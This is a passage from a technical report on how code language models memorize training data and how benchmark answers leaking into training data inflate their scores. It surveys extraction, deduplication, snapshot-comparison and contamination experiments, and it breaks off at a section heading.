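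Differences between families were much larger, up to a hundredfold, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a model recalls. StarCoder, trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen, Han and Miyao attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set. Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap between families. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile, recalled a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. The researchers could not tell whether deduplication or the change in data was responsible.

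The StarCoder counts show where the additional recall comes from. The growth figures in this table are calculated from the counts of memorized sequences.

| Language | StarCoder 1B | StarCoder 7B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 languages | about 427,000 | about 525,000 | 23% |
| Scala | 69,591 | 74,377 | 7% |
| Python | 16,425 | 20,861 | 27% |
| SQL | 7,888 | 12,755 | 62% |
| Lua | 7,534 | 13,309 | 77% |
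| R | 272 | 852 | 213% |

A model with seven times as many parameters recalled only 23% more sequences. The increase was smaller in Scala, where the small model already recalled a lot, than in languages where it recalled little. This is probably because even small models store the most repetitive code, so larger ones mainly add material that is harder to store. However, these counts were not compared with a reference model, and 32 tokens is only about three lines of code, so they must include some code the model could have predicted without memorizing it.

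Chen, Han and Miyao tested Pythia, another open model family, on equally large random samples from 17 parts of the Pile. Code from GitHub made up 91% of the sequences recalled by the 160-million-parameter model and 79% of those recalled by the 12-billion-parameter model. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had found that models recall code less than text, but they compared passages that other models had already completed, not random samples. Code is more repetitive than prose, so its large share may reflect duplication and predictability rather than anything special about how models store code.

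### Frequency and complexity in code models

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* measured what drives recall in code models. The researchers collected 25 popular Python repositories created after the release of the newest model in the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. They fine-tuned six models from three families (CodeLlama, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder) on this code in six passes. Then they cut 3,000 snippets of 100 tokens from the training files, prompted each model with the first half of each snippet and collected five attempts at the second half. Both close and exact matches counted. They left out any snippet that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

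The study reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when some cause increases by one step. The study analyzed broad types of snippet, such as licenses and documentation, separately from kinds of code, such as imports and control flow.

| Factor | Odds ratio, broad snippet types | Odds ratio, kinds of code |
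|---|---|---|
| Higher frequency in the training data | 3.17 | 8.91 |
| Higher complexity | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of recalling a piece of code. With an odds ratio of 8.91, one step up in frequency would raise the chance to about 15%. With an odds ratio of 0.38, one step up in complexity would lower it to about 0.8%.

The study measured complexity by how poorly a snippet compresses, and models more often recalled repetitive snippets, which compress well. This seems to conflict with Al-Kaswan and colleagues' suggestion that models memorize data tables because the tables are so dense with information. Both may be right, because a table can contain values that nobody could guess and still compress well when every row has the same layout. The models may also have reproduced some of the simple snippets without memorizing them, because they had become better at predicting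 code in the style of the new repositories.

### What deduplication does to recall and to coding scores

If copies cause recall, removing them should reduce it. Carlini and colleagues tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on web text with and without deduplication. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained on the full data recalled 3.6%, while a model trained on data with repeated 50-token strings removed recalled 1.2%. Deduplication made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication methods for such large datasets miss some copies, and that the most copies remain for the most copied text.

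Code gives deduplication plenty of opportunities to miss copies. Kocetkov and colleagues treated two files as near-copies when their Jaccard similarity exceeded 0.85. For two sets of words $A$ and $B$, this is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Applied to single words, this measure would keep both altered versions of the library's late-fee function. The version with two changed numbers shares 12 of 16 distinct words with the original (0.75), and the lookup-table version shares 14 of 17 (0.82). A deduplicated dataset can therefore still contain the same rule many times in slightly different forms.

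Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on Python files from The Stack, with and without near-copies, to see how deduplication affects coding ability. They tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

| Training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licenses, near-copies kept | 11.0% | 27.2% | 11.6% |
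| Permissive licenses, near-copies removed | 13.9% | 37.0% | 15.9% |
| All licenses, near-copies kept | 13.1% | 36.7% | 17.4% |
| All licenses, near-copies removed | 16.6% | 44.0% | 23.0% |

Scores rose in every case even though the models had fewer distinct files to learn from. The training runs were equally long, so removing near-copies gave the remaining files a larger share of the training. Allamanis had seen the same pattern with older methods, most of which performed worse on new code after training on duplicates, and suggested that learning the copies wastes part of a model's capacity. Coding ability therefore does not depend on recall of heavily copied code, and at least in small models the two seem to compete.

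*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* tests differential privacy, a training method that limits how far any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. Even the mildest setting cut recall of licenses by about 70% and of import statements by nearly 100%, but recall of control flow fell by only about 20%. Scores did not change significantly on HumanEval or on 45 problems taken from the fine-tuning code, where recall should have helped most.

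The models in that experiment solved the problems about as well with much less recall. But the test covers only fine-tuning on a small dataset of 2.6 million tokens. The models retained everything they had memorized before fine-tuning, and 45 problems are too few to reveal a modest drop in performance.

### Why a good model has to memorize rare cases

Removing copies from the training data improves a model, but accurate learning can still require memorization, as Vitaly Feldman argued on theoretical grounds in 2020. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning a large number of rare cases that together make up a substantial share of the whole. Many of these cases may appear only once in a training set. The learner can't tell whether such an example is a mistake or a rare case that will come up again. If it ignores all such examples, it will get the real cases wrong later. To be as accurate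 as possible, it has to memorize them all, including some that turn out to be useless.

Code has a long tail of this kind. Suppose only one file in the training data uses an obscure library, and it calls the library's connection function with the port number before the address. As with `re.sub`, a model can't deduce the order of the arguments, but if it has stored that order, it can write a correct call in a new program. Recall supports generalization here because the model uses a fact from one file to write a program it hasn't seen.

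Feldman's argument does not explain why models recite licenses. It concerns getting rare cases right, which may require storing a fact or an association but not a whole file. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) points out that the texts language models reproduce word for word are generally neither rare nor noisy.

### How much a model can store

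The number of parameters limits how much a model can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured this limit by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so models can predict it only by memorizing it. As the amount of training data increased, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized examples until they reached capacity. After that, memorization of individual examples fell as the models began to generalize.

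Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models (2024)* found about 2 bits per parameter for models that saw each piece of knowledge 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok? (2026)* found 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (2026)* cites the two higher estimates and uses a range of 2 to 4. The result depends on the kind of model, data and training.

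We can use these figures to compare the capacity of a 32-billion-parameter model with the size of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold

$$32 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 115 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 14.4 \text{ gigabytes}$$

OLMo 3, whose larger version has 32 billion parameters, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. At 2.5 characters per token, the average in the GPT-Neo data, that is about 15 terabytes of text, or roughly a thousand times the larger model's capacity.

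That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because a model that has learned general patterns only needs to store what those patterns don't predict. If this came to one bit per token, the training data would contain 6 trillion bits of unpredictable information.

| Capacity estimate | Capacity of a 32B model | Share of the training data it could store |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 14.4 GB | 1.9% |
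| 2 bits per parameter | 8.0 GB | 1.1% |
| 0.78 bits per parameter | 3.1 GB | 0.4% |

These figures are rough. Morris and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their result to 32 billion is an extrapolation. Copies take up little extra room because a model needs to store a repeated file only once, but the weights must also hold everything else the model has learned, including grammar and the rules of programming languages. If code made up a tenth of the data and the model stored nothing else, it could still hold less than a fifth of that code.

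A model of this size therefore can't have stored most of the code it trained on. It could still recall a benchmark, because benchmarks are small. Five hundred bug fixes of 33 lines each, at ten tokens per line, come to 165,000 tokens. At one bit per token, storing them all would take the capacity of about 46,000 of the model's 32 billion parameters.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

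Exact matches can arise in different ways, and Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sort them into three groups:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six duplicates in the training data. For code, this is largely standard web-page code.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows a simple pattern that repeats or counts upward, such as `23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3`. A model can continue it without having seen it.
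- **Recollection:** the sequence is neither heavily duplicated nor a simple pattern, but the model still reproduces it.

Reconstruction is generalization that happens to match a training file, and it is more common in code than in prose. Prashanth and colleagues applied these categories to Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Recitation made up most matches at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of matches in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model, while reconstruction barely grew.

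The recollection group contains whatever the other two definitions miss, and Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that much of the code in it follows templates more complicated than counting or repetition. A larger model may therefore complete more of this code because it has learned more complicated patterns, rather than because it stores more code it has seen only once or twice.

Huang and colleagues examined rare sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model completed exactly. Of these, 54% followed a template, usually with the variable parts already in the prompt. Another 21% were slight variants of other text, 17% were counting or repeating patterns, and 8% combined several common patterns. Some of the completions did not come from memory, because snapshots of the model from before it reached those sequences in training could already produce them.

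They also inserted new passages into the training data of Pythia models. After training on a passage once, in a batch with 127 other examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it. They consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller would memorize an arbitrary passage after one exposure in normal training, where batches are much larger. This result may not hold for much larger models.

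### Recall depends on general language ability

Huang and colleagues found evidence that a model does not keep its memorized text in a separate part of its weights that researchers could switch off to measure what remained. They inserted the same passages at different points in training, with equal numbers of exposures. Later snapshots, which were better at predicting language, memorized longer stretches. Models also generally memorized normal text better than the same tokens in random order, so they were using what they had learned about language to store it.

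To examine how a model produces a memorized passage, researchers replaced its internal representation of a prompt token with one computed from unrelated text while the model was writing. If the next token changed, it depended on that part of the prompt. Only some of the memorized tokens depended on the prompt in this way, and the model produced the rest by ordinary prediction from the text it had already written.

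Even verbatim recall therefore involves some generalization. In the late-fee function, for example, a model might need to store the numbers 5, 2, 7 and 12 but could predict most of the brackets, colons and `return` statements. This offers another reason why larger models recall more. Besides having more capacity, they can predict more of each passage without memorizing it, so they have less to store.

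### Why more recall need not mean a larger share of recalled answers

Larger models store more training code, but the measurements don't show that a larger share of their correct answers comes from recall. Extraction rates measure the share of training passages that a model can reproduce. The share of its correct answers that comes from recall also depends on how many problems it solves without recall.

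Suppose a small model solves 20 of 100 problems, 5 of them by recall, and a larger model solves 60, 9 of them by recall. The number of recalled answers almost doubles, but their share of correct answers falls from 25% to 15%. If the larger model instead solved 30 problems, 15 by recall, the share would rise to 50%. Both cases are compatible with the log-linear relationships.

Recall grows slowly with model size, which gives some reason to expect it to account for a smaller share of larger models' success on problems unlike those in the training data. StarCoder's count of recalled sequences rose by 23% with seven times the parameters, and OLMo 2's rose by 59% between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions. The share will fall if the number of problems a model can solve grows faster than the number of sequences it recalls. On a benchmark whose answers are in the training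 data, the share could just as easily rise, because a larger model needs fewer copies of an answer to memorize it.

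## Experiments that control what the model has seen

Extraction tests show that code models store training code, but not whether a particular correct answer depended on it. The most direct way to find out is to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included a certain piece of code. This is the comparison behind counterfactual memorization. If only the model trained on the code succeeds at a task, and does so repeatedly, the exposure caused the success.

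*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit et al., 2024) contrasts this design with searching a finished model's training data for benchmark problems. A search can show that a model scores higher on the problems it saw, but not that seeing them raised its score, because those problems may also be easier.

Training models from scratch with and without leaked benchmark data is expensive, and the main study of this kind that Singh and colleagues cite used models of 124 million parameters. Fine-tuning a finished model on the leaked material costs much less and works with larger models, but it concentrates that material at the end of training, whereas a real leak is scattered among trillions of other tokens. Researchers can also compare snapshots of a model saved before and after it trained on the code in question.

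The snapshot method needs published snapshots and training data, which developers rarely provide. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of the 50 best models on EvalPlus, a version of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests, had open training data. Both were versions of StarCoder2. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading closed models, and a developer who wanted a proper comparison would have to pay for a second training run.

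### Two snapshots of one model

Meeus and colleagues used the snapshot method on four open models. In each case the target model had trained on the code under test, and the reference model was an earlier snapshot.

| Model | Reference | What the target trained on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 32B and 7B | Snapshot from the end of the main training stage | A curated collection that includes Python, Java, C, Rust and Go |
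| StarCoder, 15B | StarCoderBase | 35 billion tokens of Python, about twice |
| CrystalCoder, 7B | Earlier snapshot | A final stage that includes Python |

The study tested only functions with logic that an owner might want to protect. A small language model selected these, and only 7 to 10% of functions qualified. The study tested 5,000 per dataset, except for Rust and Go, which had only 2,612 and 3,735. Each model received the function's signature and any code just before it, up to 250 tokens in all, but no description of what the function should do.

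Comparing behavior was the hard part, because most real functions call other files, databases or websites and can't run alone. When Meeus and colleagues had a language model write inputs and setup code, with one chance to correct errors, they got a usable result for only 12.8% of the Python functions. So they gave each function to Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The agent wrote ten inputs based on the training function alone, built stand-ins for whatever was missing, and ran the original and both models' versions. A result counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, and those inputs exercised 80% of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. The agents reached a usable result for about 90% of functions, or 80% in Rust, and took two to five minutes for each.

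The table shows the share of functions that passed the functional recall test described earlier, which uses thresholds of 80% for behavior and 0.75 for text.

| Model | Functions recalled functionally |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B | 0.3–0.5% |

Near-verbatim recall was 0.3–1.0%. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, functional recall was highest in C and Rust, at 3.4%, and about half that in Java and Go. Its rates were 20–70% higher than those of the 7-billion-parameter version, which had trained on the same data. StarCoder and CrystalCoder may have scored low partly because they are worse at writing working functions, and so would reproduce few training functions even if they had memorized many.

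Comparing against reference models mattered a great deal because the OLMo-3-32B reference already matched the behavior of up to 6.3% of the C functions, nearly twice the highest rate of functional recall in the study. Reference models also produced near-verbatim copies, but at a lower rate. In the Python set mentioned earlier, the target copied 1.6% of the functions near-verbatim and the reference copied 1.2%. Since 0.5% were copied only by the target, about 0.1% must have been copied only by the reference. In a set of 5,000, that is roughly 25 functions gained and 5 lost. Random differences between snapshots would produce about as many losses as gains, so the additional training probably caused most of the new matches.

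The execution test has limits too, because it can miss code that the target recalled. Two-thirds of the functions that the text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. One of them fetched book ratings from Goodreads. The target had plainly recalled it, reproducing the request almost word for word but with a variable name in place of the secret key. Its version scored 0.88 on BLEU but matched the original on none of the inputs.

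Meeus and colleagues also looked for a cheaper substitute for the agents. Their best language-model judge, which read both functions without running them, identified 68% of the functions that matched in behavior and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. About 2% of the functions matched, so roughly four in ten of the judge's flags would be false.

### Whether the target is simply a better programmer

The target model might match more functions just because its extra training made it better at programming. Meeus and colleagues tried to limit this problem by withholding descriptions and selecting functions with distinctive logic.

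Some of their published examples suggest recall, and others suggest generalization. The function with hard-coded values for particular cities, described earlier, calculates sales commissions in Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, with four rates for each city. The target model reproduced the table of rates. The reference model's version used American cities, with an invented flat rate for each. The signature mentions only a city and a sales volume, so nothing in it suggests Bulgaria, and programming skill alone could not produce the twelve arbitrary percentages.

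A Rust example is much less convincing. The original joins a key to a number, computes a hash (a fixed-length code derived from the text), and returns two of the hash's characters if it begins with five zeros. The reference took the same approach, including the five zeros, but it called outdated functions from the hashing library and returned the wrong pair of values. Better knowledge of the library could account for much of the target's advantage. The function also appears to solve a puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, even though the filter's instructions excluded such code. In a C example, the target correctly matched the first digits of credit card numbers to card brands, but this is public information that it could have learned anywhere in its later training.

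Meeus and colleagues compared the snapshots only on functions from the target's training data, so they can't tell whether skill or recall explains the target's 3-point gain. A cleaner test would give both snapshots similar functions that neither had trained on. Skill would explain the result if the target gained 3 points there too, and recall would explain it if the target gained nothing.

The count also misses some recall, because it excludes anything the reference model had already memorized. StarCoderBase had already trained on the Python files that StarCoder trained on again, and some of the OLMo-3 code had appeared in the main training stage. The figures of 0.3–3.4% therefore include some improvement in skill and leave out some recall. They are a reasonable estimate of the effect of one more round of exposure, but not of all the training logic a model can reproduce.

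### Many versions of the same logic

Meeus and colleagues then searched the OLMo-3 data for near-copies of each function. They separated copies with similar text from semantic duplicates, which had different text but were rated as very close by a model that compares meanings. These are the average counts for the Python functions.

| What the target model wrote | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
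|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the text | 4.8 | 55 |
| Same behavior in different text | 0.9 | 83 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 14 |

In a statistical model that included counts of both textual and semantic duplicates, textual duplicates predicted matches in text, and semantic duplicates predicted matches in behavior. The same pattern appeared in all five languages. Removing files with similar text, as Kocetkov and colleagues did for The Stack, would therefore leave much of the material that contributes to functional recall in the training data.

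It's less clear that the model recalled any one function. If 83 other functions encode nearly the same rule, deleting the one under test would probably change little. Meeus and colleagues compared a model trained on the whole later collection with one that was not, so they measured the collection's effect. The duplicate counts also cover every function the target matched, including those the reference matched too. Common logic is easier to write from general knowledge, which could produce some of the correlation without recall.

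In this report's terms, a model that learned a table of commission rates from dozens of slightly different programs is still recalling it, because the rates came from training and can't be worked out. But when the shared logic is an ordinary algorithm, learning it from 83 examples is hard to distinguish from generalization.

### Planting test answers before training

The snapshot experiments concern ordinary training code. To learn what exposure does to a test score, researchers plant test material in the training data. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, asked whether it matters which parts of a test problem leak. For a task that translates Java into C#, they distinguished four kinds of leak:

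- **Input-only:** the training data contain the Java program.
- **Output-only:** the training data contain the C# answer.
- **Unpaired:** they contain both, but in separate places.
- **Paired:** they contain the Java program followed directly by its C# answer.

They trained two small models from scratch, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and GPT-2 (150 million), for 20 passes through the data. For each leak, they added the test material to a collection of Java or Python functions and removed an equal number of other samples to keep the amount of training the same. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 ordinary examples of the task and tested them.

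None of the four leaks raised scores significantly. The GPT-2 result was surprising because the model had trained 20 times on the test questions with their answers. Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The scores below are for Java-to-C# translation, measured with a version of BLEU that ignores very common code fragments and runs from 0 to 100.

| GPT-2 | No leak | Paired leak |
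|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 21.0 | 34.8 |
| After full fine-tuning | 30.9 | 30.9 |

The model had stored something useful, but fine-tuning removed the advantage this gave it. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the advantage mostly lasted through five passes and then faded. Similarly, Salerno and colleagues more than halved StarCoder2's extraction rate by fine-tuning it on other code. Neither result is strong evidence about large models that are fine-tuned lightly for their size.

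Yang and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training for larger models, so they took functions from the published training data of LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder and compared each with a copy with renamed variables and functions, changing `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, for example. When a description and its code had appeared together in training, both models scored higher on the original than on the renamed copy in all 16 comparisons. The relative gains on code generation ranged from 5.6% to 21.8%, but the effect was small in absolute terms. The largest relative gain was a rise from 4.7 to 5.8 points out of 100. The other three kinds of leak produced no significant gain.

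Renaming code is an imperfect substitute for removing it from the training data, because renaming can itself change the score. In one unpaired translation test, LLaMA did about 7% better on the renamed copies, with almost no variation between runs. This difference is as large as some of the gains in the paired tests. The consistent results across 16 comparisons still suggest a real effect, but the from-scratch experiment is better evidence that exposure caused it.

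If the pairing result holds, a benchmark's answers distort its scores most when they appear next to its questions in the training data. Bug reports and their fixes often appear together this way, since training sets such as The Stack v2 include pull requests.

### Leaking a benchmark during fine-tuning

In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) fine-tuned three small models on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the problems in HumanEval or MBPP, then scored them with tests that run the code they write. In general, the more of a benchmark a model had trained on, the higher it scored on that benchmark, while its score on the other changed little. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder, which did worse after training on a quarter of the problems, possibly because it had already memorized some of the benchmark and the new training disturbed that memory.

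They also tested the models on problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rewritten with a new setting but the same algorithm, so the original solutions remained correct. For example, a task about splitting a string into words became one about extracting keywords from blog posts for a recommendation system. People checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that 95% were consistent with the originals. The table shows the share of problems solved within three attempts.

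| Model | Original problems, no leak | Original problems, after leak | Rewritten problems, no leak | Rewritten problems, after leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 82% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 88% | 31% | 24% |

The leak added 60 points to the smaller model's score on the original problems but did not raise its score on the rewritten ones. With the leak, going from three attempts to ten raised the score only from 82% to 85%. Without it, the score rose from 22% to 34%. This is consistent with recall, since a model that has stored an answer tends to return it every time.

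The leaked model had stored programs that would also have passed the rewritten tests, but it didn't use them. At least for small models after heavy exposure, the stored code seems to have been closely tied to the wording of the question.

### How much of a leak survives rewording

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether recall can be detected by rewording the questions and looking for a drop in the score. They found that this audit, which assumes recall depends on exact wording, can miss most of a leak. Their questions came from mathematics and science, not programming.

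They took 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and leaked a random half of them into the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model four times. They had also written paraphrases of every problem that kept the numbers, facts and answer, and they never trained on those. Fine-tuning can change a model's general ability, so they subtracted the change on the 100 problems they had not leaked:

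$$\text{effect of leak} = \left(\text{change on leaked problems}\right) - \left(\text{change on other problems}\right)$$

They calculated this effect separately for the original wording and the paraphrases. An audit that compares the two wordings measures only the difference between those effects.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording (points) | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Gap visible to an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
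| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, so the audit could not detect that share. The 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%, which means the audit could miss as little as half of the gain or all of it. StableLM gained 18 points from the leak, yet in the audit it would have scored slightly lower on the leaked wording than on the paraphrases. OLMo-2's large gain was partly protection from a loss, because in its first training run its score fell 34 points on the problems that had not leaked.

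The audit failed completely on multiple-choice science questions in the one model tested. Leaking the questions with their correct options raised accuracy by 49 points on the leaked wording and by 51 points on reworded questions with the same options. The model could recognize the stored answer among the options. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options as well, 24 points of the gain remained.

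Models fine-tuned on leaked problems in *DyCodeEval* gained nothing on rewritten versions, while those in *CleanScore* kept most of their gain. One likely reason is that *DyCodeEval* changed its problems more. A paraphrased math problem keeps its numbers, which may be enough for a model to recall a short answer. A programming problem moved to a new setting has fewer such cues, and the model must produce a whole program. Also, unlike *CleanScore*, *DyCodeEval* did not subtract any general decline caused by fine-tuning, which could have hidden a modest benefit on the rewritten problems.

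None of these experiments tested a model on light paraphrases of leaked programming problems, so the 76% can't be applied directly to code. But it weakens the argument that a coding model is free of contamination if its score holds up when questions are reworded. A test for contamination has to change the problem enough that a stored answer no longer helps.

### Buggy and fixed versions of the same line

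So far, exposure has mostly helped models give correct answers, but public code also contains mistakes that a model can recall. Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its fix. They checked whether the buggy and fixed versions appeared in The Stack v2, using a compact index of short character strings from the dataset.

Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, both appeared for 13%, only the fix for 14%, and only the bug for 7%. The researchers then tested StarCoder2 and two other models trained on The Stack v2. They gave the models the code leading up to each bug, collected five completions, and looked for exact matches with either version.

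The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, even when they had seen neither version, so recall of these lines can't explain the general preference. The bugs may be natural things to write, since programmers wrote them and reviewers let them through. The models wrote the bug most often when they had seen only the bug. Having seen only the fix made them just slightly more likely to write it.

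Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two versions. The results depend on how one combines token probabilities into a single score. The table shows how often the fix scored higher under StarCoder2-7B, using either the geometric mean of the token probabilities or the probability of the least probable token.

| Seen in training | Preferred the fix, geometric mean | Preferred the fix, least probable token |
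|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 68% |
| Neither | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 51% | 73% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 78% |

The geometric mean follows exposure, differing by 18 points between seeing only the fix and seeing only the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take the steady preference in the other column as a sign that the model has learned something about correctness. That is doubtful, because this preference was weakest when the model had seen the fix and strongest when it had seen the bug. The measure may reflect some other difference between the groups.

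This is an observational study, because nobody assigned bugs to the training data at random. Bugs that appeared without their fixes had survived for 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) on average, compared with 4,735 for pairs the index did not find. Long-lived bugs may be the ones that look most like normal code, and a model would be more likely to write those even if it had not seen them in training. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose at random which lines to plant in the training data with the bug and which to plant with the fix.

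### Recall in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers train code models further after next-token training, and each later stage could increase or reduce recall. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) tracks planted examples through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on code, then train a separate reward model to predict which completions people like. Finally, the code model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and training makes completions like the high-scoring ones more likely.

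The researchers generated several thousand Python programs and introduced them at different stages of training. Most of the tests used Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. An example counted as memorized if the trained model nearly reproduced it but a control model that had not seen it did not.

| Where the examples entered training | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% |
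| Reward model's training data | 0.9% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning, after 70 passes | Under 0.5% |
| Direct training on preferences, without a reward model | 18.2% (Gemma 2B), 19.5% (Gemma 7B) |

The gap between the first two rows makes sense given how much information the code model receives. Fine-tuning shows it every token of the example, while a reward model trained on the example gives it only a score for its own output. In one run, where the researchers let the code model drift far from its starting point, it learned to write nothing but `#`, which starts a Python comment. The reward model had probably learned to favor comments, which made up 40–50% of the lines in the planted programs, and its scores passed on that crude preference without any of the programs' text.

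Of 319 examples the model memorized during fine-tuning, 43–47% were still memorized after reinforcement learning. The researchers also planted invented file paths containing people's names, and the model returned these paths in 54.8% of cases after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and cut it to 12.6% when the penalty was weak.

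Recall of the prompts stayed below 1% with a larger model (Gemini Pro) and other datasets. The comparison with direct preference training is less exact because it used different models.

Much of the reinforcement learning for current coding models bases its reward on software tests. A test result also carries little information about any particular text, so the model should learn little from it about a reference answer it never sees. But during training, a model can find a working solution by trial and error, be rewarded for it, and repeat it when the same problem appears in a benchmark. That would also be recall, and Pappu and colleagues did not test for it because they looked only for text from the examples they had planted.

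## Benchmark answers in training data, and scores on seen and unseen problems

Researchers can plant benchmark answers in training data only when they train the model themselves. For other models, they have to rely on accidental differences in which answers the training data included. If the training data are public, they can search them for a benchmark's answers, then compare the model's scores on problems whose answers they found with its scores on the rest. If the training data are secret, they can compare its scores on problems published before and after the training cutoff.

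Both designs are observational, so a gap between seen and unseen problems is evidence of recall only if nothing else explains it. For example, the seen problems may have been easier, and contest problems may get harder each year.

### Searching a corpus for benchmark answers

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the GitHub files of the Pile and the Python files of The Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 MBPP problems. They slid a window through the files one character at a time and scored each stretch of text by how few edits would turn it into the solution. They then ran the 500 closest matches for each problem through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that compares code structure and ignores names and spacing. They counted an answer as seen if either measure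 gave a perfect score of 100.

| Benchmark | Answers found in the Pile | Answers found in The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP (500 problems) | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The Stack's developers had already run a string-matching filter to remove both benchmarks, and these answers got through.

The counts could be too low, because Riddell and colleagues searched for only one solution per problem. Neither measure would detect a correct answer with a different structure, like the lookup table for library fees. The counts also include false matches. For example, the reference solution to one MBPP problem counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more, and Dolos gave a perfect score to a function that counts values of zero or less.

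StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, did much better on problems whose answers were in that dataset. Its largest version solved 71.2% of the seen MBPP problems and 33.8% of the unseen ones. On HumanEval, it solved 64.5% and 22.6%, respectively. StarCoderBase dates from 2023 and has since been surpassed, but few stronger models have training data that anyone can search.

StarCoderBase scores much higher on problems whose answers were found in its training data, but these are a minority of the problems. If it had solved the seen MBPP problems at the same rate as the unseen ones, its overall score would have been 33.8% instead of 41.6%. On that assumption, exposure to the answers accounts for a little under a fifth of its MBPP score and about a quarter of its HumanEval score.

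### Whether the seen problems were easier

To check whether the seen problems were easier, Riddell and colleagues gave them to CodeGen-NL-16B, which had trained on the Pile and not on The Stack. It solved 11.5% of the 104 MBPP problems whose answers are in The Stack and 19.6% of the whole benchmark, which works out to about 22% of the remaining problems. The problems StarCoderBase had seen were therefore harder than average for CodeGen-NL, so easiness is a poor explanation for StarCoderBase's advantage.

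The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. Of the 20 answers in the Pile, 16 are also in The Stack, so no model can serve as an unexposed comparison for most of them.

Only two of the 18 MBPP answers found in the Pile also turned up in The Stack, yet the largest StarCoderBase solved 55.6% of those 18 problems and 41.1% of the others. The 18 may be familiar exercises that are easier for any code model, or The Stack may contain solutions that the search missed. With so few problems, the difference could also be chance, and the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase did slightly worse on them than on the rest.

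A model won't necessarily use an answer that appears in its training data. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. Similar solutions appear at least ten times in The Stack, but StarCoderBase wrote a loop that adds up every number below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that understanding the question was the harder part. Similarly, the models that Chen, Pusarla and Ray fine-tuned on leaked problems had stored working programs but failed when the question was reworded.

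### Whether contamination changes the ranking of models

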